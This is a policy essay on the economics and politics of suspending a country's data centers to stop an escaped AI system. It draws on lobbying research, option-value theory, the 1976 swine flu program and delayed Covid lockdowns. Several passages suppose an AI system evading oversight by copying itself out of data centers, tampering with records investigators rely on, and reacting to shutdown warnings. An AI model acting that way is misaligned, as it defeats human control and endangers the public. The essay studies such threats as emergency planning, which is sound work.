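Research on lobbying in general has produced conflicting findings. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found that the side with more money did not reliably win, and that on most issues nothing changed. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared 1,779 proposed policies with the preferences of different groups. It found that wealthy people and business groups had considerable influence, while average citizens had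 almost no independent influence.

Baumgartner and colleagues argued that existing policy reflects earlier contests that powerful groups won, so defending it takes less effort than changing it. The American government has no specific power to halt a running AI system, so an operator that opposes such a power only has to help prevent a new law. Supporters of the power need majorities in Congress and a president's signature.

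Lobbying seems to matter less once officials believe there is an emergency. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours, even though the company was spending millions of dollars a year on lobbying. Anthropic regained permission to offer them 18 days later. Its contacts in Washington may have helped, but so may its new filter and its promises to the government. Two new models were also much easier to give up than a country's data centers would be.

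The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies have most influence over technical questions that voters ignore. A decision to switch off a country's data centers would be front-page news, but the rules written beforehand would attract far less attention. Those rules would determine which buildings count as data centers, who gets an exemption, how often operators must hold drills and who pays compensation. In Britain, regulations will settle much of the detail of the October amendment, and the companies that the government plans to consult will know far more than ministers about what is running in each building.

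## Why a government waits for more evidence

A government could have good reasons to hesitate before suspending its data centers, even if no operator had lobbied it. A warning that an AI system has escaped may be wrong, and another day of investigation might expose the mistake. But if the warning is right, the system might copy itself during that day to places where nobody could stop it. Simple arithmetic shows when the delay is worth the risk. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real quantities.

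### When a suspension is worth its cost

Suppose the government must decide immediately and cannot reverse its decision. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of the suspension, L the loss if the danger is real and the government does nothing, and e the share of that loss that a timely suspension would prevent.

The government pays C whether or not the warning is true. It prevents a loss of eL, but only if the danger is real, so the expected benefit is p times eL. It should suspend if this exceeds C, which means that

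p > C/(eL)

Let C be 2 percent of annual GDP, slightly more than a country produces in a week. Let L be 50 percent of GDP and e be 0.5, so a timely suspension prevents a loss of 25 percent of GDP. The threshold is then 2/25, or 8 percent.

Even if a government followed this rule perfectly, suspending its data centers every time the probability reached 10 percent, nine out of ten suspensions would be false alarms. Harvey Fineberg, a physician who studied the American response to a feared swine flu pandemic in 1976, described the problem in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization's *Swine flu of 1976* (2009). When a catastrophe is unlikely, a person who accuses officials of overreacting will usually turn out to be right. Similarly, advising a friend not to insure a house this year is bad advice even though the friend will probably not need the insurance.

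The threshold is lower for a narrower suspension. If withdrawing a single model cost 0.01 percent of GDP and prevented only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would be 0.2 percent. A government could reasonably withdraw a suspect model on evidence far too weak to justify closing every data center.

### What a day's delay gains and loses

Most governments could wait at least a day. They can decide whether to wait by comparing suspending today with investigating today and suspending tomorrow unless the warning proves false.

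Waiting a day helps if the warning is false and the day's evidence shows it. The warning is false with probability 1 − p, and a day's evidence exposes a false alarm with probability s. The government therefore avoids C with probability (1 − p)s, which saves it (1 − p)sC on average.

Waiting hurts if the danger is real and the emergency passes the point of no return that day, after which a suspension can no longer prevent the harm. If h is the chance of this in a real emergency, the government loses the benefit of suspending, eL, with probability ph. Its average loss is pheL. Waiting a day is therefore better only if

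(1 − p)sC > pheL

With p at 0.1 and s at 0.3, waiting saves an average of 0.9 × 0.3 × 2 percent, or 0.54 percent of GDP. It loses an average of 0.1 × 25 percent × h, or 2.5 percent of GDP times h, where h is the chance of passing the point of no return that day. The saving and the loss are equal when h is about 0.22, so the government should wait if h is lower and act if it is higher.

Suppose leaders give the visible cost of a suspension twice its proper weight. They think waiting saves 1.08 percent of GDP, so they will wait unless h exceeds about 0.43. If h is 0.3, they wait when they should act, because the delay saves 0.54 percent of GDP on average but loses 0.75 percent. In an economy the size of Britain's, the net loss is about £6 billion. Doubling the weight also raises the probability needed to justify any suspension from 8 to 16 percent. At a probability of 10 percent, these leaders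 would refuse to act even if waiting were not an option.

The next table keeps the same values of C, L and e. It gives the highest daily chance of passing the point of no return at which waiting a day still makes sense:

| Probability that the danger is real | Evidence has a 10% chance of exposing a false alarm | 30% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 22% | 43% |
| 20% | 3% | 10% | 19% |
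| 50% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

Evidence is worth less the longer it takes to arrive. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. If investigators needed four days to get a 30 percent chance of exposing a false alarm, the 22 percent limit in the top row would cover all four days, allowing a risk of no more than about 6 percent a day. The risk might also rise each day if the system was copying itself, as infections multiplied while governments debated pandemic lockdowns.

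A warning that survives serious checking becomes more credible. If Monday's checks had a 30 percent chance of exposing a false alarm and did not find one, the probability that the danger is real rises from 10 to about 14 percent. The highest acceptable risk for a second day of waiting then falls from 22 to 15 percent. An uneventful Monday is reassuring only if a real emergency would probably have become visible by then, though leaders may feel reassured anyway.

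Investigators could also mistake a real emergency for a false alarm, especially if the AI system had altered the records they were checking. If the chance of this error were 5 percent when the danger is real, the expected cost would be 0.125 percent of GDP, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 22 to about 17 percent.

### Option value and irreversible harm

The savings from waiting are an example of option value, which economists first worked out for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article the same year, asked how to decide on a permanent development when its future benefits are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version, in which an owner can either develop a piece of land now, which removes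 any later choice, or preserve it and choose again when the benefits are known.

An owner who preserves the land can pick whichever use turns out to be better. An owner who settles the future use today can only pick the one that looks better on average. With E standing for the average over everything that might happen, the difference is

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

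This is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts can always make the choice they would have made before.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs £1,000 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for £100 this year. Next year the price will change permanently to either £150 or £50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth £1,100 today, so building now yields a profit of £100. If the firm waits a year, it can see the new price and build only if the price has risen. Waiting yields a profit of £650 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth about £295 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable.

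Fisher proved that the land and factory problems have the same mathematical form. He also found that waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something during the delay and can still act on it afterward. In the rule for suspensions, s measures the learning and h measures the risk of losing the ability to act. A government that waits without investigating takes that risk for no benefit.

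The same theory can also support early action. In the land problem, building is irreversible, so doing nothing keeps the options open. But doing nothing may be the irreversible step in an AI emergency, because nobody can recall an escaped system once it has copied itself widely enough. Suspending data centers would then resemble preserving the land, since the government could switch them back on later.

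But a suspension can also cause irreversible harm. Officials can restart servers, but they cannot recover a week's lost output or undo the harm to a patient whose operation came too late. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that both the costs of a policy and the benefits it affects may be irreversible. Since both suspending and waiting can cause irreversible losses, the choice between them depends on the size and probability of each loss.

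A government might also suspend first and investigate while the servers are off. If it could lift the suspension as soon as the warning proved false, a false alarm exposed on the first day would cost it one day of suspension instead of the whole of C, so waiting would save much less. In the example, one day of a week-long suspension costs about 0.29 percent of GDP, which lowers the highest acceptable risk of waiting from 22 to about 3 percent. The case for acting early is strong when a restart is quick and cheap, but weaker if restarting takes weeks, as it did in South Korea, because even a one-day suspension could then be very expensive.

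### When nobody knows the probability or the loss

One objection to this kind of calculation is that officials will not know p. American health officials had this problem in 1976, after a new influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. The virus resembled the one that had caused the 1918 pandemic. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that more than a month after the outbreak, there was still no evidence either way about whether a pandemic would follow.

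David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control, called a swine flu pandemic a "strong possibility" and recommended vaccinating the whole country. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a report the government commissioned afterward, reconstructs what happened next. David Mathews, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, asked for the probability of a pandemic, and an official answered "Unknown." Mathews reasoned that it must be above zero and that this was enough to require action. The same morning, he wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

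Most of the experts on the CDC's advisory committee later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of an epidemic much lower, at figures such as 2 or 20 percent. Some may have thought of severity separately. If the chance of an epidemic was 2 percent, and the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918 was also 2 percent, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500. Sencer and his superior were proud of having refused to give a number, because they thought giving one was unscientific. So Mathews supplied his own, and he treated a possibility as a forecast.

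A rough probability range would have been more useful than none. With a threshold of 8 percent, an official who believes the probability is 2 percent should not act, and one who believes it is 20 percent should. They do not need to agree on an exact figure, but they do need to find out why their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Words can hide this disagreement. Fineberg pointed out that people call an event "possible" whether its chance is one in ten or one in a million.

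*Reflections*, the closing chapter of the swine flu report, recommends asking experts who will not give numbers what evidence would change their minds and what their new view would be. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, asked a similar question in March 1976, but nobody answered it.

The loss L is even harder to estimate, because some people believe an escaped AI could cause human extinction, and there is no agreed way to value that in money. If L were 100 years of GDP, the threshold would fall from 8 percent to 0.04 percent. If L had no limit, the threshold would be zero, and the government would have to suspend its data centers after every rumor. The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in climate economics in 2009. If the probability of extreme outcomes does not fall fast enough as they get worse, the expected loss can be infinite, and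 the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends on where the analyst caps it.

Sencer and Millar, the colleague who ran the vaccination program, came close to accepting the unlimited view in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They called the cost of a pandemic "inestimable but astronomical" and argued that officials should err on the side of overreaction when lives are at stake. That is reasonable for a vaccine, which costs little compared with a pandemic, but much less convincing for a national suspension, which would itself cause deaths. Gruetzemacher's warning that a wide shutdown could cause a supply chain catastrophe implies that C, the cost of suspending, might have no clear ceiling either.

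A government can still test whether its uncertainty about L affects the decision. If L could be anywhere from 50 to 500 percent of GDP, the probability needed to justify a suspension ranges from 8 percent at the lowest L to 0.8 percent at the highest, so a probability of 10 percent is enough in either case. But the highest acceptable daily risk of waiting falls from 22 percent to about 2 percent as L rises across that range. Officials who agree that they should eventually act may therefore disagree strongly about whether they can wait another day.

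### How a false alarm weakens later warnings

President Gerald Ford announced a swine flu vaccination program in March 1976, but the expected pandemic never came. Clinics began giving the vaccine on October 1 and had vaccinated more than 40 million people when officials stopped the program on December 16. By then, doctors had found that Guillain-Barré syndrome, an illness that can cause paralysis and occasionally death, was about seven times as common among people who had received the vaccine as among those who had not. The risk of dying from the vaccine was roughly one in two million, and a real pandemic would have been far more dangerous, but without one even that small risk was hard to defend.

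In February 1977, the new health secretary dismissed Sencer. *Reflections* predicted that the CDC's next proposals for preventing disease would be "tagged as crying 'wolf'". It also quoted a television reporter who had considered the CDC almost the last agency in Washington above suspicion.

Evidence of damage among ordinary people is weaker. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, a modeling study, describes a loss of public confidence and lasting effects on people's willingness to be vaccinated. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effects on the general public were small, but noted that nobody had good information about them. They found much clearer damage among doctors, journalists, members of Congress and officials. For a suspension, these people may matter more, since they would have to decide whether to believe the next warning.

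The rule for suspending can include the effect of a false alarm on later decisions. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a real emergency in the next ten years, and a false alarm today would make the government 20 percentage points less likely to act in time. If a timely suspension would prevent a loss of 25 percent of GDP, the false alarm adds an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.2 × 25 percent, or 1 percent of GDP. This raises the probability of danger needed to justify suspending from 8 to about 11.5 percent. In this example, the risk of a false alarm justifies waiting for somewhat stronger evidence, but not waiting until the danger is more likely than not.

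### Why leaders may give the visible cost too much weight

A suspension's costs begin on the first day, and everyone can see them. Voters who lost a week's wages, for example, would know exactly what it had cost them. But the harm a suspension prevents never happens, so even a minister who made the right decision may be unable to prove that it was right.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) provides the best-known evidence that voters overlook prevented harm. It compares federal spending on natural disasters with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004, separating relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. To isolate the effect of spending, it controls for lasting differences between counties, national changes between elections, disaster damage, and each county's previous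 vote.

Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the president's party's share of the vote there by about 0.77 percentage points. Each additional vote cost an average of about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

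Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so short memories did not seem to explain why voters rewarded relief but not preparedness. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and relief that helped a whole community, such as grants for clearing debris, won no detectable votes. Almost all preparedness spending also benefits whole communities, which may be part of the reason voters did not reward it. A suspension would have the same political disadvantage, because it would protect everyone a little without paying any individual directly.

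Voters may value prevention more than these election results suggest. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed Americans for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* and found that a large majority preferred spending on prevention to spending on relief, even when it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Ballot measures to pay for disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. Voters may simply hear less about prevention, since a new flood wall gets less news coverage than a rescue.

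Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. State legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. A minister who believes the same might delay a suspension because they overestimate the backlash. But the paper's surveys asked about spending money, mostly on future projects, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would react if their government closed their bank to prevent a disaster they could not see.

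Fear of blame can prolong the delay. Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep difficult questions off the agenda, pass decisions to others or wait until they can join a majority. In an AI emergency, a minister could send the warning to another expert panel or wait for a larger country to act first. Either step might be sensible, but it would also protect the minister from blame.

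In 1976, though, fear of blame pushed leaders to act. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that no one could explain to voters after a pandemic that the probability had seemed too low to act on. One official imagined that if the government stockpiled the vaccine without using it, critics would say, "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator."

The cost of acting probably explains the difference. The vaccination program had a budget of $137 million, about 0.007 percent of American GDP that year. A suspension that cost 2 percent of GDP would be nearly 300 times as expensive relative to the economy, and its victims would be visible immediately. A leader who feared blame might therefore withdraw a single AI model too readily and wait too long to suspend a country's data centers.

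Leaders may also overestimate the value of avoiding blame. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. However, people in an experiment have not lost their own wages or hospital treatment, so the public might be less forgiving in a real suspension.

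### Costs at home and benefits abroad

A government that counts only its own citizens' losses has another reason to wait. Suppose an escaped system is running in ten countries of equal size and, if it is dangerous, would cost each of them 50 percent of GDP. If all ten suspend their data centers, they prevent half of that loss, or 25 percent of GDP in each country. If each suspension contributes equally, one country acting alone prevents a tenth of that, or 2.5 percent of its own GDP, at a cost of 2 percent. It should act alone only if the probability of real danger exceeds 80 percent. For the ten countries acting together, the threshold is still 8 percent.

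At a probability of 30 percent, each of these ten governments could correctly calculate that it should not act alone, and all would be worse off as a result. This could happen even if none of them were biased or afraid of voters. A binding agreement to act together could solve the problem, because each country would then pay 2 percent of GDP to help prevent the whole 25 percent loss.

The assumption that each suspension contributes equally may be too optimistic. If the system could survive in any one country and rebuild itself, nine suspensions might achieve very little, and each government would want proof that the others had acted before it switched off its own computers. If most of the system was in one country, suspension there would matter much more than elsewhere. That country's government might have good reason to act alone, although most of the people it protected could not vote for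 it.

### Telling sound judgment from bias

Waiting makes sense when officials expect specific evidence soon and will still be able to act on it. Suppose a monitoring tool reports that an AI agent is sending copies of itself out of a data center. Engineers have already cut the building's network connections, and they can check within six hours whether the tool is faulty. The check has a high chance of exposing a false alarm, and the copies have no obvious way out in the meantime. Closing every data center in the country before the check is done would be hard to justify.

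Delay looks more like bias if the agent has already appeared in three countries and ministers ask for "more certainty" but can't name a test that would provide it. It also looks more like bias if they set a deadline and then extend it when the evidence doesn't clear the system. Ministers may also weigh the options unevenly, because operators can quickly estimate the revenue lost to a suspension, while nobody may have estimated the risk of waiting another day.

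The 1976 program went wrong partly because Sencer combined decisions that had different deadlines. Vaccine manufacturers grew the virus in fertilized eggs, and if they slaughtered their roosters as usual that spring, they could not resume production for several months. The government therefore had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, but it could have waited until after March to decide whether to inject 200 million people in the autumn. Fineberg called the single "go or no-go" decision the fundamental flaw in the strategy.

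Alexander favored a pause between making the vaccine and using it. CDC staff had rejected stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to give protection, and in that time influenza could spread through a city and reach other cities by plane. In terms of the waiting rule, they thought h was high. State officials who doubted the program later claimed they could have vaccinated people within two months of another outbreak, but two months would have been too long if the CDC was right about how fast the virus could spread.

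The case for waiting became stronger as the months passed without another outbreak. In June, the lack of new outbreaks was weak evidence that the virus would not spread, because the 1918 virus had not spread widely until late summer, after a first outbreak in the spring. The evidence was stronger by October, but the government began vaccinating anyway. It had never said what would make it stop, and the program was harder to change because Ford had announced it himself.

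A government facing an AI warning could likewise prepare for a suspension before deciding whether to order one. It could tell hospitals to print patient records, ask grid operators to plan for a sudden loss of demand, and draft the legal orders. These steps would cost far less than a suspension and would make a later one faster. But as with any advance notice, an escaped system might react before the shutdown.

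Officials could also agree in advance on a trigger. For the vaccine, *Reflections* suggested starting injections once there was a second outbreak of a given size. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) argues that triggers appeal to politicians because they make an unpopular step look automatic. But politicians can also override them, as governments in Sweden and Germany did when they softened automatic pension cuts shortly before elections. A trigger for suspending data centers would also have to come early enough. If it required confirmed copies of the system in a second country, the emergency might already be irreversible.

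## What delayed pandemic lockdowns show

In March 2020, British ministers asked their scientific advisers when to start imposing restrictions to slow Covid-19. The advisers proposed triggers based only on the number of patients in intensive care. Most of those patients had caught the virus more than a week earlier, so the triggers would have lagged behind its spread. On March 23, ministers ordered a national lockdown, which closed most shops and told people to stay at home. A public inquiry has since concluded that they acted a week too late.

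### Why a week mattered

Early in an epidemic, infections grow by multiplication. If N₀ people are infected today and the number doubles every T days, then after t days it is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

If infections double every three and a half days, 1,000 become 4,000 in a week and 16,000 in two. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London who advised the government, later put the British doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days, in a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). At that rate, waiting a week multiplies infections by 3.2 to 3.7.

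Delay also makes restrictions last longer. Suppose restrictions halve the number of infections every two weeks, and a government will lift them once infections fall to 125. Starting from 1,000 infections, that takes three halvings, or six weeks. If the government waits a week and infections rise to 4,000, it takes five halvings, or ten weeks. The government has postponed the economic damage by a week, but the damage then lasts four weeks longer.

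### What ministers knew

Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, described these weeks in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The government's first plan was to contain the virus by testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating anyone infected.

On March 2, government modelers wrote that up to four-fifths of the population could catch the virus and one in a hundred might die, according to The Business Standard's *Johnson listened to his scientists but was slow to sound the alarm*. That implied more than 500,000 deaths. The next day, Prime Minister Boris Johnson made a joke of the fact that he had not given up handshakes, even on a visit to a hospital with Covid-19 patients.

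On March 5, SAGE, the panel of scientists that advises ministers in emergencies, saw no scientific reason to give up containment yet. But it told the government to plan for wider restrictions within one to two weeks. Vallance's statement compares the cases officials knew about with estimates from data that arrived later:

| Date in March 2020 | Cases known at the time | Estimate from later data |
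|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 85 | 247 |
| March 5 | 115 | 296 |
| March 9 | 319 | 650 |
| March 10 | 373 | 915 |
| March 12 | 590 | 1,802 |

Officials knew of between a third and a half of these cases, and even the later figures leave out most infected people. SAGE estimated on March 10 that 5,000 to 10,000 people had the virus. It believed Britain was four to five weeks behind Italy and would reach the peak of its epidemic in 10 to 14 weeks without restrictions.

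Scientists also caused delays because they wanted to agree first. Ferguson's team published its first estimate of the share of infected people who die on February 11. The official modeling group wanted comparable results from several independent teams, so it did not include an estimate in its consensus statement until March.

On March 12, the government moved on from containment and asked people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days. Johnson said stricter measures were likely "in the next few weeks". Eight people in Britain had died by then.

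### What they feared

Vallance later gave three reasons for the delay. Doctors and scientists worried that restrictions would harm people's health, for example by isolating the elderly. Politicians resisted measures that affected liberty and the economy. Officials also had to work out the legal and practical details of policies that nobody had prepared.

The advisers also worried that the country might act too early. They expected a severe lockdown to postpone the epidemic until the government lifted the restrictions, perhaps in winter, when hospitals are busiest. They hoped instead to lower and lengthen the peak by adding each restriction at the right moment. According to BBC News, Vallance has since accepted that they were wrong to think they could control the epidemic so precisely.

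Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment, and thought it best to wait until the World Health Organization accepted there was a pandemic. Hallett's inquiry called this the wrong approach, according to Pym, the BBC's health editor.

Accounts differ on whether fear of public fatigue delayed the lockdown. At the press conference on March 12, Whitty said that people's enthusiasm tends to flag, and Vallance warned that households asked to isolate too soon would get fed up. Yet Vallance does not believe that concern about fatigue affected the timing. SAGE's minutes from the next day called the evidence for fatigue weak and advised against using it to delay measures that the epidemic required. *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025) found that several government teams worked on behavioral questions and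 that nobody was clearly accountable for the advice on fatigue.

### What changed their minds

On Friday, March 13, SAGE concluded that slow reporting had hidden many cases and that Britain might be further into its epidemic than the group had thought. The same day, the health department stopped testing people outside hospitals because it had too few tests. The government therefore had much less information about the epidemic just as the numbers were becoming alarming.

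On Saturday morning, Vallance emailed three of the modelers that he wanted "to push for faster action", and they broadly agreed. He and Whitty then told Johnson that the right time for the planned measures might come sooner than expected.

At 12:31 a.m. on Sunday, one of the modelers, Graham Medley, warned that within days enough people would have caught the virus to overload the health service three weeks later. At 3:36 a.m., Ferguson wrote in an email marked "Urgent" that the government would have to close schools and universities and cut contacts outside home and work by at least 75 percent to keep intensive care units within their limits. He thought this would probably mean closing non-essential shops, bars, restaurants and cinemas for at least four months, and longer if the government delayed. By 10:24 a.m., Vallance had told Johnson's group that stricter measures were needed.

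The warning of 500,000 deaths was almost two weeks old by then. Ministers learned that weekend that within days it might be too late to save the hospitals. Until then, they had been comparing the definite costs of a lockdown with a disaster that seemed months away.

Even so, the British government moved in steps. On Monday, March 16, Johnson advised people to avoid non-essential contact and work from home. Schools closed later that week, followed by pubs, restaurants, gyms and cinemas, according to the Saudi Gazette. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote privately to Johnson on March 22, amid concern that these measures were still too weak. Johnson announced the lockdown the next evening.

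### The Inquiry's findings

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its *Module 2 Report* on these decisions in November 2025. Hallett summarized the response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". She found that by March 23 ministers had no alternative to a lockdown, but only because they had failed to act earlier. If the restrictions of March 16 had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

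Her best-known finding is that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave, up to July 1, 2020, by 48 percent, or about 23,000. allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided* reports that most witnesses agreed the lockdown came about a week late, and that Matt Hancock, then health secretary, thought it should have come three weeks earlier. Hancock's date would have been about March 2, when Britain had fewer than 100 known cases.

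The estimate of 23,000 comes from *Key Epidemiological Drivers and Impact of Interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 Epidemic in England* (Knock and colleagues, 2021). Ferguson's group modeled how the virus spread in care homes and among the wider public, and adjusted the model to match regional data on tests, hospital patients, deaths and antibodies. When they ran it again with earlier restrictions, simulated deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95 percent interval 15,900 to 38,400). An earlier lockdown might have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives.

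In February 2026, Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation said in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the Inquiry's summary was wrong to claim that modeling had "established" the figure of 23,000. The regulator also confirmed with Ferguson that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of March 16 a week earlier. The figure therefore measures the benefit of introducing both sooner. Nobody has used this model to estimate the effect of moving only the lockdown earlier.

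The Inquiry's secretary replied that "established" had been too definite, but that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and still stood (Connah, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*). The medical researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further than the regulator and accused the Inquiry of presenting speculation as historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). The estimate also covers deaths only up to July 2020, and the Inquiry did not claim that fewer people would have died over the whole pandemic (BBC News, *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*).

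Knock and colleagues also found that only the national lockdown consistently made infections fall. This counts against Hallett's suggestion that earlier voluntary measures might have been enough. But the lockdown replaced those measures after only a week, so it is hard to tell from the data what they would have achieved in a month.

The delays in autumn 2020 are the best evidence that a lack of information was not the only reason ministers acted late. By September, Britain had far more tests, better data and the experience of the spring, and scientists had long predicted a second wave. Hallett found that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have prevented the longer one that began in England on November 5. The Welsh government was advised on October 5 that it needed further restrictions but did not begin its two-week lockdown until October 23, according to the UK Covid-19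 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, and its cases grew slowly enough that it avoided a national lockdown that autumn.

### Earlier action in the United States and New Zealand

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University asked the same question about the United States in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020). They modeled infections in each county, using data on commuting between counties, and estimated how transmission fell after March 15. They then simulated the same decline starting earlier.

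The May 2020 preprint of "Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States" estimated that starting one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by May 3, or 55 percent of the total. Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000, or 83 percent. The published version gave a somewhat lower figure for one week. Like the British model, this one shifted all changes in behavior to an earlier date, including those people made without orders. Americans might have been less willing to stay home on March 1, when few of them knew anyone who was ill.

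New Zealand announced its lockdown on March 23, 2020, the same day as Britain, but much earlier in its epidemic. It had 102 known cases and no deaths, while Britain had recorded more than 300 deaths. New Zealanders spent less than five weeks under the strictest rules, and on June 8 their government lifted almost all restrictions inside the country. England kept most of its restrictions until July 4. New Zealand's output fell by roughly 11 percent in the second quarter, compared with about 20 percent in Britain.

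New Zealand is a remote island country with relatively few visitors, so its success does not show that Britain could have done the same. It also kept its border largely closed until 2022, and Auckland spent more than three months in lockdown in 2021. Early action shortened the first set of restrictions but did not remove the need for later ones.

### What the lockdowns cost

The British economy shrank by 10 percent in 2020, counsel told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (*Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023*, 2023). Output fell by a record 25 percent between February and April, only partly because of the lockdown, according to an Inquiry passage quoted by UnHerd (2024).

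In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data on visits to 2.25 million American businesses to study how much of such a fall is due to government orders. They compared similar businesses in the same commuting area that were under different rules because a state or county border ran between them. In one such area, the towns on the Illinois side had a stay-at-home order and those on the Iowa side did not.

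Customer visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those points. Customers stayed away mainly because they were afraid, and they stayed away more where more people had died. The orders also moved customers from businesses that had to close to those that could stay open, such as from restaurants to grocery stores. Because the study compared businesses on either side of a border, it would have underestimated the effect of an order in Illinois if that order also frightened people in Iowa.

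Scandinavian data support the same conclusion. *Social Distancing Laws Cause Only Small Losses of Economic Activity* (Adam Sheridan and colleagues, 2020) uses bank records to compare spending in Denmark, which closed much of its economy, and Sweden, which did not. Spending fell by 29 percent in Denmark and 25 percent in Sweden.

Acting early may also have reduced the economic damage. *The Sooner, the Better* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Torre, 2020), a World Bank paper, estimated output in Europe and Central Asia from daily electricity use, air pollution and travel, and found that restrictions reduced economic activity by about 10 percent. Countries that acted earlier in their epidemics had smaller economic losses and fewer deaths, partly because they could use milder restrictions. These countries may have differed in other ways, such as having more capable governments or more time to learn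 from Italy.

### The skeptics' case

Some economists believe that lockdowns saved few lives, whenever they began. In *Did Lockdowns Work?* (2023), Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke combined earlier studies of the spring of 2020 and concluded that lockdowns in Europe and the United States had reduced Covid-19 deaths by an average of 3.2 percent compared with the mildest policies. That amounts to about 6,000 fewer deaths in Europe and 4,000 fewer in the United States. UnHerd (2025) accused Hallett of refusing to consider peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected mortality.

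The skeptics' result fits Goolsbee and Syverson's. If people were already staying at home, an order could not do much more economic damage or prevent many more infections. Sweden seems to support this. It closed universities and schools for older teenagers and banned large gatherings, but otherwise relied mainly on advice. By several measures, its excess deaths over the whole pandemic were among the lowest in Europe.

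Critics reply that governments usually imposed their strictest rules where the epidemic was already worst, which makes the rules look less effective than they were. Herby and his coauthors also left out studies that compared early lockdowns with late ones, so their average is weak evidence of how much harm waiting a week does. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed the evidence in *COVID-19: Examining the Effectiveness of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* (2023). It concluded that restrictions reduced the spread of the virus, especially when governments combined several and introduced them while infections were low.

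By the summer of 2020, Sweden's Covid-19 death rate was about five times Denmark's and ten times Norway's. Sweden's commission of inquiry judged in 2022 that the country had been fundamentally right to rely mainly on voluntary measures, but that it should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020. The commission and Hallett disagreed about compulsion but largely agreed about timing.

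### How far the comparison holds

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, compared the dangers of the pandemic with those of AI in *Possible Takeaways from the Coronavirus Pandemic for Slow AI Takeoff* (2020). Some people expect society to handle AI safely if it improves gradually, because there will be time to learn from early problems, notice warning signs and agree on what to do. Krakovna pointed out that the pandemic had offered the same opportunities and that many governments had still responded badly. She was writing about AI development in general and did not discuss shutting down data centers.

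The comparison with delayed lockdowns is closest if an escaped AI system is copying itself while investigators study it. Ministers would again see the costs of acting before they saw the harm. Waiting could also make the eventual suspension more expensive, as it made lockdowns longer. If the system spread from one building to a whole cloud region while officials hesitated, they might have to switch off many thousands of customers instead of a few hundred.

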